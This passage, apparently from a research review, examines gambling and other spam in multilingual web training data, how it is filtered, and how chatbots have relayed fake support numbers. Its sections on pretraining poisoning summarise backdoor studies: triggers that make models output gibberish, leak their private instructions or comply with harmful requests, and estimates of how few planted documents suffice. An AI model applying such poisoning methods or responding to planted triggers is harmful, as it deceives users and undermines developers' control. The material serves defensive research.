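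Results from AlOtaibi and colleagues give some idea of how much scores vary by chance. They trained three Arabic models with 1.2 billion parameters on different samples of the same dataset, and the standard deviation of the models' average accuracy was 0.35 percentage points. In a separate comparison, training on fully filtered and deduplicated Arabic text gave accuracy 0.42 points higher than training on raw text, which is not much larger than that standard deviation. The Thai models were a tenth of that size and were evaluated on different tests, so their scores could vary more or less.

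The researchers added the gambling, adult and personal information filters in the same step, so the Thai improvement, even if it is real, can't be attributed to removing gambling pages. The comparison with FineWeb2 tests the whole pipeline, and in that comparison one benchmark score rose while the other fell. To isolate the effect of gambling spam, a researcher would have to train several models with and without the pages that only the gambling classifier flagged, keeping the total amount of text the same.

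Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues also continued training an existing model with 8 billion parameters on their full dataset. Its SEA-HELM score rose from 39.31 to 43.42, but its safety score fell from 17.21 to 6.62. This is better evidence for the dataset as a whole, but they trained no version with the gambling pages left in, so it doesn't show whether removing those pages helped.

### Audits of multilingual datasets

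Early audits mostly checked whether a dataset was in the right language. *Quality at a Glance* (2021), by Kreutzer and colleagues, covered 205 language-specific datasets and found at least 15 with no usable text. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) checked Google's own data in the same way and found that, on average, 16% was in the wrong language and another 10% was boilerplate or otherwise low-quality.

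Later datasets had more of their text in the correct language. *GlotCC* (2024) reports an average of 93% across a random selection of 653 languages, excluding those its auditors couldn't identify. This score doesn't measure spam, because a Thai casino page in a Thai dataset counts as being in the correct language.

For the HPLT audits, Burchell and colleagues had speakers of 22 languages read 200 random documents per language. On average, about 10% of the documents looked unnatural, and up to 30% did in some languages. Documents from newer Common Crawl releases were about half as likely to look unnatural as those from older releases or the Internet Archive. They suggest this is because Common Crawl began ranking domains by harmonic centrality in 2017. If so, the improvement probably comes from avoiding junk domains rather than hacked sites.

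For HPLT 3.0, native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read an average of 348 documents each. "Unnatural" text included lists of words meant for search engines, large amounts of boilerplate and obvious machine translation. The ranges in this selection are 95% confidence intervals:

| Language | Unnatural text | Menus, cut-off text and similar faults | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 24–30% | 4–7% | 0–1% |
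| Japanese | 13–23% | 47–61% | 0–1% |
| French | 10–21% | 13–23% | 0–1% |
| Persian | 8–15% | 35–45% | 1–4% |
| Chinese | 2–8% | 0–5% | 0–2% |
| Hindi | 1–6% | 20–33% | 0–4% |
| English | 0–5% | 29–43% | 0–1% |

The ranges account for sampling error but not for differences between readers. Of the two people who read Czech documents, one called 34% unnatural and the other 1%. The difference between Czech and English in the table could therefore be largely due to readers' differing standards.

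A bigger problem for the study of spam is that the choice of languages depended on who was available. None of the 23 languages is in the table of betting phrases, so the inspectors never read the parts of the data where gambling spam appears to be worst.

*Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022) compared three datasets by having native Basque speakers rate 100 documents from each without knowing which dataset they came from. Additional readers rated some of the same documents to measure disagreement. The native speakers rated the dataset from selected Basque websites much higher than mC4 and CC-100, which came from general crawls.

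Cleaned datasets can also have faults that readers would overlook. *SomaliWeb v1* checked the Somali part of the older HPLT dataset and found that 17% of the documents were exact duplicates and 56% contained wrongly decoded characters, which appeared as nonsense symbols. An exact word list would miss any spam term containing one of these symbols.

### Machine-translated pages

Machine translation lets one person publish the same page in dozens of languages at almost no cost. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) collected 6.4 billion sentences that had translations elsewhere on the web. About 57% appeared in three or more languages. These translations were worse than those of sentences that appeared in only two, and the researchers concluded that machines had probably produced most of them. They also concluded that such text makes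 up a large share of the online text in smaller languages.

Most of this text isn't injected spam, but a casino can translate its advertising the same way, and the result may be grammatical enough to pass rules meant to catch keyword lists. In HPLT 3.0, the Javanese phrase for "soccer betting" occurs 35,000 times. Almost all Javanese speakers also read Indonesian, so few businesses advertise in Javanese, and machine translation is a plausible source of the phrase.

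Some translated pages are easy to remove because the translation software leaves recognisable tags in the HTML. Burchell and colleagues deleted pages with such tags, but say that their dataset still contains machine-generated text because it remains difficult to detect. A classifier labelled 3.3% of their English documents as machine-translated. The classifier is only moderately accurate, and on a hacked site the translated block may be too short to change the page's label.

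### Word lists, classifiers and human readers

The remedy that takes the least work is a word list, which a native speaker can write in a day. Local slang makes the best entries. In the Indonesian study by Zagi and colleagues, the slang word "gacor" was a more reliable sign of spam than the English word "bet". A list translated from English would miss such words, and even a native list needs updating as spammers change their vocabulary and spelling.

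A classifier can learn from words that nobody listed, but only if its training examples are suitable. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained three fastText quality classifiers for Arabic, each on a different mix of good and bad text, and compared their output with human ratings of 100 pages. The text of half the pages came from Common Crawl's plain text files, and Trafilatura extracted the text of the other half.

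| Classifier | Plain text files: accuracy | Plain text files: F1 | Trafilatura: accuracy | Trafilatura: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 0% | 58% | 16% |
| B | 92% | 0% | 70% | 55% |
| C | 56% | 21% | 92% | 92% |

Classifier A labeled 94% of the 50 plain text pages correctly but identified none of the good ones. At most three of the pages were good, so rejecting every page would score at least 94%. Classifiers A and B were trained with plain text files as their examples of bad text, and may have learned to associate the format itself with low quality. Classifier C, which was trained with Resiliparse's output instead, did much better on Trafilatura's text. A Thai gambling classifier could fail in a similar way if a developer used it with a different extraction tool from the one that produced its training text.

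Large language models can label pages where human annotators are scarce, but the labels may depend on the language of the instructions. AlOtaibi and colleagues had a model rate the educational value of 10,000 Arabic pages, once with English instructions and once with the same instructions in Arabic. The Arabic instructions produced lower scores, and the model followed them less reliably. Developers who use a model to label gambling pages should therefore have native speakers check a sample of the labels, as the Thai team did.

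Human readers are the best judges of what belongs on a page, but they can read very little of a corpus. If someone reads 348 documents and finds no injected spam, the true rate could still be almost 0.9%, or nearly one document in 115. Reading is also much slower for people who don't know the language. According to *Quality at a Glance*, a native speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, while a rater unfamiliar with a language could need up to two hours.

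Combining word lists, native speakers and a classifier would probably work best. Native speakers could read pages flagged by a word list, with the web address visible, and mark the lines that don't belong. Those lines could then be used to train a classifier for that language, which would score each line separately. The auditors for *GlotCC* looked at addresses and visited the original pages when they couldn't identify a language. Doing the same for spam would help distinguish a casino's own advertisement from one on a hacked ministry site.

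## Training experiments with junk text and planted claims

Some spam gets past the filters in every language. Training similar models with and without it would be the most direct way to measure its effects. Nobody appears to have done this with injected spam, but researchers have run two related kinds of experiment. In the first, they add or remove junk text that promotes nothing in particular, then measure the model's knowledge and skills. In the second, they plant a specific claim, or a trigger meant to set off a certain behaviour, then test whether the model repeats the claim or responds to the trigger.

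### Junk and the storage of facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how junk affects the number of facts a model stores. Nobody knows how many facts a real web page contains, so they had a program write short biographies of invented people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer were random, so they could easily calculate the information in a biography. Choosing one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a whole biography takes about 50 bits.

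They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on these biographies, then divided the number of bits each model had learned by its number of parameters. Across a wide range of sizes, models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

For the junk experiment, an eighth of the training tokens came from the useful biographies. The other seven eighths came from biographies of 100 million more invented people. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so training took eight times as long. With 200,000 useful people, each junk person would appear about 1.4 times on average, which is far too rarely to learn much. (A footnote in the paper gives 0.2, which seems to leave out the factor of seven.)

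The last column below applies the results to a hypothetical model with 10 million parameters, at 50 bits per biography.

| Training text | Times each useful fact appears | Storage compared with no junk at 100 appearances | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | Same | 200,000 |
| 7/8 varied junk | 100 | 20 times lower | 10,000 |
| 7/8 varied junk | 300 | 3 times lower | 67,000 |
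| 7/8 varied junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower | 154,000 |
| 7/8 varied junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 2 times lower | 100,000 |
| 7/8 varied junk, useful text labelled | 300 | Same | 200,000 |
| 7/8 repetitive junk | 100 | Same | 200,000 |

The models in the first two rows saw the useful facts equally often, so the junk itself caused the loss. But junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. A model probably learns those 1,000 biographies early, and they barely change its parameters afterward, while 100 million random biographies keep changing the parameters throughout training.

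A casino footer repeated on thousands of pages resembles the repetitive junk, while generated pages full of invented reviewers, prices and addresses resemble the varied junk. The real amounts are much smaller than the 87.5% junk in the experiment. Wettig and colleagues found 2.2% of filtered English tokens on spam and advertising pages. The junk biographies were also written in the same style as the useful ones, whereas casino spam has its own vocabulary, which should make it easier for a model to learn separately from other text.

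### Source labels

For the "labelled" rows in the table, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, which reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned from the training text alone that the token came before facts that would appear again. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org could do the same on real pages.

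In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web document's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens of the DataComp-LM dataset, averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. The same model trained without domain names averaged 55.7, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Adding domain names also helped models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and models trained on C4 and RefinedWeb.

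These gains also appeared on the DataComp-LM data, which a classifier had already filtered strictly, so they don't show that labels protect a model from junk. Gao and colleagues also replaced the domain names with meaningless codes and concluded that labels mainly serve to group documents from the same source.

A label can also shift the quality of a model's answers toward what is typical of the labelled source. Gao and colleagues gave a model trained on labelled text common-sense questions with different web addresses in front of them and no worked examples. The model answered 60.9% correctly after the address of a trivia site, 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address.

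A domain label would probably mislead a model when the spam is on a trusted domain, though nobody seems to have tested this. Most pages on the hypothetical council site are accurate, so the model would learn more from any text that follows the council's name, including the 60 casino words in the footer. If hijackers instead fill a small college's domain with 30,000 casino pages, most text after the college's name is spam, and the model may learn less from the genuine pages.

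Gao and colleagues used the full host name, such as en.wikipedia.org, as the label, so a hijacked subdomain would get its own label and not affect the main site's label. Links inserted into the main site's own pages would still share its label.

### Removing the worst pages

Gao and colleagues also ran a filter ablation as a reference point for their labels. They took a 250-billion-token pool of DataComp-LM text, kept the 70% of documents that a fastText classifier scored highest, and trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on them. The model's average benchmark score rose from 55.7 to 56.0. Its score on HellaSwag, the sentence completion test, fell from 66.7 to 65.5, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 37.8.

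A gain of 0.3 points is small, but the researchers started with text that the same classifier had already selected, so the worst pages were gone. Like the Thai ablation, the comparison used only one training run per version. It suggests that after one good round of filtering, a second adds little. It doesn't measure the effect of spam, since the classifier removes poor pages of every kind and keeps good pages that have spam in the footer.

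### Random tokens

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added random tokens to training data to imitate garbled pages and decoding errors. They trained models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a dataset of 8 billion tokens, with random tokens making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the mixture.

Ru and colleagues measured the models' loss (the natural logarithm of the perplexity) on clean text. The loss rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. For example, a 1% increase would raise a loss of 3.00 to 3.03 and the perplexity from 20.1 to 20.7. Some of the increase occurred because the models trained on less clean text in the same number of steps, and the gap shrank when the researchers corrected for that.

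They describe the training text as a mixture,

P_mixed = α × P_noise + (1 − α) × P_clean

where α is the share of noise, and assume that a passage of noise never looks like a passage of clean text. A model predicts each token from the tokens before it. After a run of gibberish it can predict more gibberish, and after ordinary prose it can go on predicting prose, so learning one needn't spoil the other. Ru and colleagues prove that under this assumption, a small enough share of noise leaves the best possible model unchanged.

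Injected spam breaks the assumption where ordinary text turns into spam. On the council page, the first casino word comes right after ordinary prose about bins, so the model learns that a casino advertisement can follow such prose. After a few casino words, the context looks like spam and the assumption holds again. A single 60-word block therefore creates one misleading transition, while casino links scattered through an article create many.

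The effect on practical tasks was just as small. Ru and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' output for four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. It fell to 69.8% with 5% noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary instead of all of it. But a slightly more complex classifier showed no loss from this noise either, so the damage may depend on the test.

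### Social media posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects with readable junk from Twitter/X in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They trained four existing chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters further on mixtures of junk and better posts, then gave them instruction training with 5,000 examples.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. By the first definition, junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while the better posts had over 100 tokens and no reactions. By the second, a language model sorted posts by content, and junk meant things like clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B on science questions, which it answered with written reasoning, and on a test of finding and combining information in long texts:

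| Share of junk | Popular posts: science | Popular posts: long texts | Clickbait: science | Clickbait: long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

The clickbait columns are more relevant to spam, since advertising uses the same capital letters and "today only" offers. In those columns, even 80% junk made almost no difference, and scores fell only when the better posts were all gone. The popular posts did more harm, but they were also much shorter than the posts they replaced, and training on texts of under 30 tokens might well make a model worse at reading long ones. Xing and colleagues found that popularity predicted the overall damage better than length did.

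In their wrong answers, the models often skipped reasoning steps. More instruction training and more clean text restored some of the lost performance, but not all of it.

This experiment is very different from pretraining on a collection that contains spam. The junk came at the end of training, in one block of about 1.2 million tokens, after the model had learned to follow instructions, whereas injected spam is spread thinly through trillions of tokens, with good text before and after it. Xing and colleagues limit their conclusions to Twitter/X data and the models they tested.

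### Planted brand preferences

In the second design, researchers decide in advance what the model should learn. Graf and colleagues did this in the other half of their study, where they added planted text directly to the training data instead of following it through the pipeline. For each of three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions and answers favouring the first company. They put 40 of each set into the training data and used the other 20 as a test.

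The experiments used models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on web text from Dolma 3 with poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. Each test question compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the company names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

The largest base model scored 52.5% when trained without planted text and 71.5% at the highest poison rate. After instruction training on clean examples, the poisoned model scored 54.0%, only 2.6 points above a clean model with the same training. The table shows how many points planted text added at the lowest and highest rates. The second column is calculated from the amount of training text, which was about 40 tokens per parameter.

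| Parameters | Planted tokens at 0.001% | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | After instruction training, 0.001% | After instruction training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

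At the highest rate, the largest model was trained on about 52 million planted tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per example, that is about a million examples. They were made from only 40 texts, so each text appeared about 26,000 times. This may explain why the largest model's score hardly changed between 0.01% (71.2%) and 0.1% (71.5%).

The 2.6 points that remained after instruction training are weak evidence of a lasting effect, because they amount to fewer than two of the 60 test questions. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, instruction training would remove nearly all of the preference from models of the size that companies sell, but the largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters.

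Graf and colleagues also varied the form of the text. Some examples labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", some used "Q" and "A", and some had no labels, as in an ordinary comment. The unlabelled form is the closest of the three to spam. All three forms worked about equally well on base models. After instruction training, the largest model trained on the unlabelled version scored 0.3 points below the clean one, so the effect had disappeared.

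### Why some planted text lasts longer

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that planted preferences survived later training. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. The planted text covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer, and always gave the wrong answer to the factual ones. After two stages of clean training (one on example conversations and one on preferred answers), the models still leaned towards the planted side on questions they had not seen.

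If the planted text was divided evenly, each of the 100 pairs got about a million tokens. That is far fewer than the 52 million that Graf and colleagues gave one pair in their largest model at the highest rate, yet the preference lasted longer. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used different data for the later training. They also wrote the planted conversations in the formats of five existing chatbots, which may have helped the preference carry over into chat. Neither study tested whether these differences explain the result, so it isn't clear how much of a planted preference would survive in a commercial chatbot.

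The same study tested three attacks that used a trigger. One made the model answer with gibberish, one made it repeat its private instructions, and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The first two survived the later training. The third did not make the models measurably less safe, but it made their answers less coherent when the trigger appeared.

The gibberish attack worked even at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones, so an ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

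### Two hundred and fifty documents

A poison rate of 0.001% amounts to much more text for a large model than for a small one, because larger models usually train on more tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rate or the number of documents matters. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on about 10 or 40.

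Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers added the trigger to 300 test passages and measured how much the perplexity of the model's continuation rose. At a rise of 50, the text was visibly damaged. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

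The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The extra clean text made no visible difference, probably because the trigger appeared only in the planted documents, so nothing in the clean text contradicted what the models learned from them.

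Clean text is more likely to contradict a planted brand preference, since many web pages discuss Boeing. Results from Graf and colleagues allow a rough comparison of models trained on similar numbers of planted tokens at different rates. The preference shifted by 9.5 points in a 65-million-parameter model trained on 260,000 planted tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and by 11.1 points in a 709-million-parameter model trained on 284,000 at 0.001%. But it shifted by 16.0 points in the 150-million-parameter model after 600,000 planted tokens, and by only 11.2 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after 520,000. The number of planted tokens seems to matter more than the rate, but clean text may still weaken a preference somewhat.

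Souly and colleagues also found that a planted behaviour can fade. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly made the switch less reliable, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the planted text. They did not test whether any of their triggers survive instruction and safety training, so 250 documents is the number needed to affect a base model.

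### Medical falsehoods

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used GPT-3.5 to write false medical articles that could plausibly appear on a web page, and replaced part of the Pile, an open dataset, with them. Models trained on this data were more likely to repeat medical errors, even when the articles made up only 0.001% of the training tokens. These models did as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on clean data.

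The models in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* were small. The supplement describes six models with 1.3 billion parameters and poison rates of 0.5% or 1%, and larger ones with 4 billion parameters trained on 104.7 billion tokens. The researchers paid less than $100 for 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens. Poisoning 0.001% of a larger model's training tokens would take only about 1,700 of these articles.

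The researchers tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as a medical term followed by "risks" or "treatment", and people reviewed the continuations. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports that harmful continuations increased by 4.8% at the 0.001% rate. A news article reposted in Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that, in tests with false claims about vaccines, over 7% of answers were harmful at that rate and over 10% at 0.01%. The first figure is an increase and the other two are totals, so they don't necessarily conflict.

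NYU Langone, the hospital where the lead researcher works, says that an attacker could hide such articles in a web page's invisible HTML. Spammers used the same method on most of the hacked Indonesian pages. But Alber and colleagues put their articles directly into the training batches, so the study doesn't show how many would survive text extraction and filtering.

The method also made the false text unusually effective for its size, because every article was fluent, about one medical topic, and deliberately wrong. Pages that sell pills on hacked university sites also contain medical claims, but many of these pages are lists of drug names and prices.

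### Why ordinary spam is different

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that an attacker who can only publish on the web doesn't have the access needed to alter the later stages of training. The same is true of spammers, so injected spam has to act through pretraining, and whatever it teaches the base model must survive the clean training that follows.

Most spam is also poorly suited to teaching a model anything specific, because its content varies. Thousands of operators promote different brands, and one hacked page can advertise a different casino each month. The texts planted by Graf and colleagues, by contrast, all supported the same preference. If half had favoured Boeing and half Airbus, they would not have taught the model to prefer either.

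Spam also rarely makes a claim. A footer that reads "online slots bonus free spins" doesn't state that one casino is better or safer than another. Training on it can make a model more likely to produce those words together and to produce them after a council's address. None of the tests described above would detect that, because they have a model compare two named companies or continue a sentence about a disease.

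The planted texts of Graf and colleagues, and of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, are questions with answers, which matches how people usually use a model after training, as a chatbot. A list of links gives the model no example of when to mention a casino. GPT-4o's trouble with its own gambling tokens also suggests that exposure to spam phrases, if it had any, did not make it good at using them.

It is also hard to say how much consistent spam would be enough. In their largest model, Graf and colleagues got a clear shift in preference from 520,000 tokens of planted text, which was 0.001% of the training text. The council's casino block is about 80 tokens long. If the effect depends on the number of tokens, about 6,500 such blocks would match that amount in a model of any size. If it depends on their share of the training text, matching that share in Dolma 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens would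 take about 740,000 blocks. Both estimates are for blocks that survive filtering, and the blocks would have to make one claim as clearly as the planted texts did.

### Spam that resembles planted text

Some spam is more uniform than this. The table below pairs each kind of spam with the experiment whose text it most resembles, and the last column is an inference from that experiment.

| Kind of spam | Most similar experiment | Likely effect on a base model |
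|---|---|---|
| Keywords in random order | Random tokens (Ru and colleagues) | Very small |
| The same casino footer on thousands of pages | Repetitive junk (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Little loss of knowledge, but the phrases become more likely |
| Generated pages with invented people and prices | Varied junk (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Loss of rarer facts, if there is enough of it |
| Comments that recommend one brand over a rival | Unlabelled brand preferences (Graf and colleagues) | A preference, most of which later training may remove |
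| One false phone number next to a company's name on thousands of sites | Rare triggers (Souly and colleagues) and false articles (Alber and colleagues) | The model may learn the number |

The phone number is probably the closest match. Fraudsters who pose as an airline's support line want every page to show the same number, so the text is consistent. It makes a definite claim, often under a heading such as "How do I call the airline?", which resembles a question with an answer. The false number appears nowhere else, much like a trigger. The airline's name appears elsewhere, often next to the real number, so clean text would contradict the claim. A small hotel whose real number is on three web pages would have much less of this protection than a large airline.

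A new casino brand has a similar advantage. If its name appears only in its own advertising, a model has no other source of information about it. Planting 520,000 tokens changed a base model's preference even though Boeing and Pfizer already appear in a lot of ordinary text. Roughly one word in 230 (0.4%) in the Azerbaijani part of HPLT 3.0 is "mostbet". This rate is about four times the highest poison rate in the two studies of planted brand preferences, but a brand name alone isn't a claim, and the rate would be much lower in a multilingual mixture.

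Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page that mentions one lottery game 67 times. Those mentions probably teach a model less than one mention on each of 67 pages would, because the model can soon predict the name by copying it from earlier on the page. Similarly, Souly and colleagues needed more planted examples to get the same effect when they packed many of them into the same training batch.

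A more direct experiment would use real spam. Researchers could collect pages that Common Crawl captured both before and after a hack, train one set of models on the clean versions and another on the hacked ones, and ask both sets about the brands and phone numbers in the spam. Each set would need several models to separate the effect from chance. This would take little compute at the sizes Graf and colleagues used, since their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in about nine hours on four computing nodes.

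## Spam seen in the answers of deployed systems

Fraudsters have put fake customer-service numbers on reputable websites, and public chatbots have passed some of them on to users. The models may not have learned these numbers in training, because many chatbots use retrieval. The system searches the web for pages that match the question and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. A fake number can therefore reach users soon after a fraudster posts it, without any change to the model.

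### Fake support numbers on university and government sites

In July 2025, the security company ZeroFox searched for how to contact a travel company. One of the first results on Bing was a PDF with fake contact details, stored on a University of Michigan file-sharing drive. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) reports that in the previous 24 hours, people had shared dozens of such PDFs there, which named companies in several industries. ZeroFox also found fake contact details on the sites of other universities and of Pennsylvania's Gaming Control Board.

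The fraudsters wrote many of these pages as questions about how to contact a company. They also reposted the text on other sites, such as the book review site Goodreads. One phone number from a PDF on a University of Texas site then appeared in an AI-generated answer on Google. ZeroFox reproduced this with other numbers and brands, but does not report how many questions it asked or how many of the answers were false.

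In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described a similar campaign, which it believed was the first of its kind, although ZeroFox had reported one five months earlier. An AI assistant, which Gizmodo identifies as Perplexity, gave a scam number as the official Emirates reservations line. A question about British Airways produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave several fake Emirates numbers. In other tests the systems gave the right number but also drew on pages that contained scam numbers.

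Aurascape's announcement gives no success rate either. When Gizmodo asked Perplexity for the Emirates number, the chatbot refused to give one and recommended the airline's own website. The company may have fixed the problem by then, or the chatbot's answers may vary.

Three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported the largest campaign in September 2026. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), they detected attacks that used the names of 374 brands, including airlines, travel platforms and banks. Thousands of new posts appear every day on government and university sites and on social media. Some of the phone numbers in these posts contain emojis or unusual characters, which help them get past filters but don't stop AI systems from reading them. People who call reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges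 far more than the official fees. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) adds that the campaign also spreads fake email addresses and links.

The researchers named ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews as affected systems. The fraudsters targeted 374 brands, but chatbots may have given false numbers for only some of them.

Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its security bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next.

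### Why retrieval is the likelier explanation

The University of Michigan PDFs were at most a day old when ZeroFox found them. A model can learn from a new page only when its developer trains it again, but a search tool can find the page as soon as a search engine indexes it. The file format also makes training less likely, because the pipelines described earlier start from HTML pages and a PDF would need a separate route into the training data. The copies on Goodreads would not need one.

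Gizmodo also explains that the systems in Aurascape's tests retrieved the numbers for individual answers, and that the spam had not corrupted the models. Other accounts distinguish less clearly between retrieval and training. Bullock writes in *SEO Poisoning*, a post on ZeroFox's blog, that fraudsters are in effect training language models to repeat fake information, but the post's example is a chatbot that finds a page and cites it.

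After a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had given a scam number for Chase Bank, the marketing agency Seer Interactive tested phone numbers more systematically. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, it put 178 questions about companies' phone numbers to seven AI systems. The systems gave a number 91% of the time. When an answer cited a page, the number was on that page 93% of the time, which suggests that the systems usually copied numbers from pages they had just retrieved.

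The 36% in the title is the share of numbers that did not match the company's customer-service page. Many of those could be genuine, since large companies have several phone lines, and the agency did not count scam numbers. The overall figure is 64%, but the agency's figures for individual systems range from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. An overall figure can't be lower than every system's own score, so the individual figures probably measure something else.

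Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, tested seven AI search engines with queries about 100 malicious sites. They rated 47% of the responses as risky, and 34% cited the harmful content directly. These rates are high partly because the researchers built every query from a known malicious site, and some queries included its web address. They also removed sites where hackers had added pages to a harmless domain, so the test doesn't cover injected spam.

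*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) counted the websites that both kinds of search engine returned. Of 125,555 domains, 439 (about 0.35%) were labeled malicious. This figure probably misses most injected spam, because a university site with a few fake PDFs would rarely get that label.

### Checks that separate training from retrieval

Three checks would help to show where a fake number came from:

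| Check | Evidence for retrieval | Evidence for training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question with search switched on and off | The number appears only with search on | The number appears with search off |
| Ask a model whose training ended before the spam appeared | It gives the number with search on | Only newer models give the number with search off |
| Search an open dataset for the exact number | The number is absent | The number is present |

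Switching off search is the most direct way to check whether a model learned spam in training. This works especially well for phone numbers, because a random guess at the seven digits after an American toll-free prefix has about a one in ten million chance of being right. If the model still gives the exact scam number, it almost certainly learned the number in training, unless the user's question contained it.

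Willison (2024) describes a man who found a suspicious phone number through Google, pasted it into Meta's chatbot and asked whether it was a Facebook helpline. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. Willison calls the answer a hallucination, meaning the model made it up. The man had supplied the number himself, so the case doesn't show that the model had seen the spam in training or through search.

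Answers vary, so a tester must ask many times. If a system gives a fake number in 5% of its answers, a tester who asks ten times has a 60% chance of seeing none, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Gizmodo's quick test is therefore weak evidence that the problem was gone. OpenAI's objection about reproducibility is also weak, because an answer that appears one time in 20 would still mislead many people if enough of them asked.

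For the second check, the tester must know when the spam first appeared, which is difficult if fraudsters reuse old numbers. The dataset search is the weakest of the three checks for a commercial chatbot. Finding a number in FineWeb shows that it can get through one pipeline, but OpenAI or Google may have filtered it out of their own data, and their crawlers may have collected numbers that FineWeb lacks. The search program should also remove emojis and convert unusual characters to ordinary digits, or it could miss the disguised numbers in the September 2026 campaign.

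Nobody appears to have published the results of all three checks for a fake support number.

### Scam links in code written without search

Computer code written by models provides better evidence that spam in their answers comes from training. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) tested models without search tools. They started with 28,570 pages from lists of known scam sites and had language models write programming requests that the pages might seem to answer. They then gave the requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. On average, 4.24% of the programs these models wrote contained a link that at least one of three security services flagged as malicious.

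The researchers also tested seven models released in 2025 on 1,377 requests, chosen because all four earlier models had failed on them. The newer models produced malicious links in 12.9% to 47.3% of cases, but given how the requests were chosen, these rates don't show that the newer models are worse. Even the 4.24% rate is probably higher than a typical programmer would see, because the researchers wrote every request to match a scam page.

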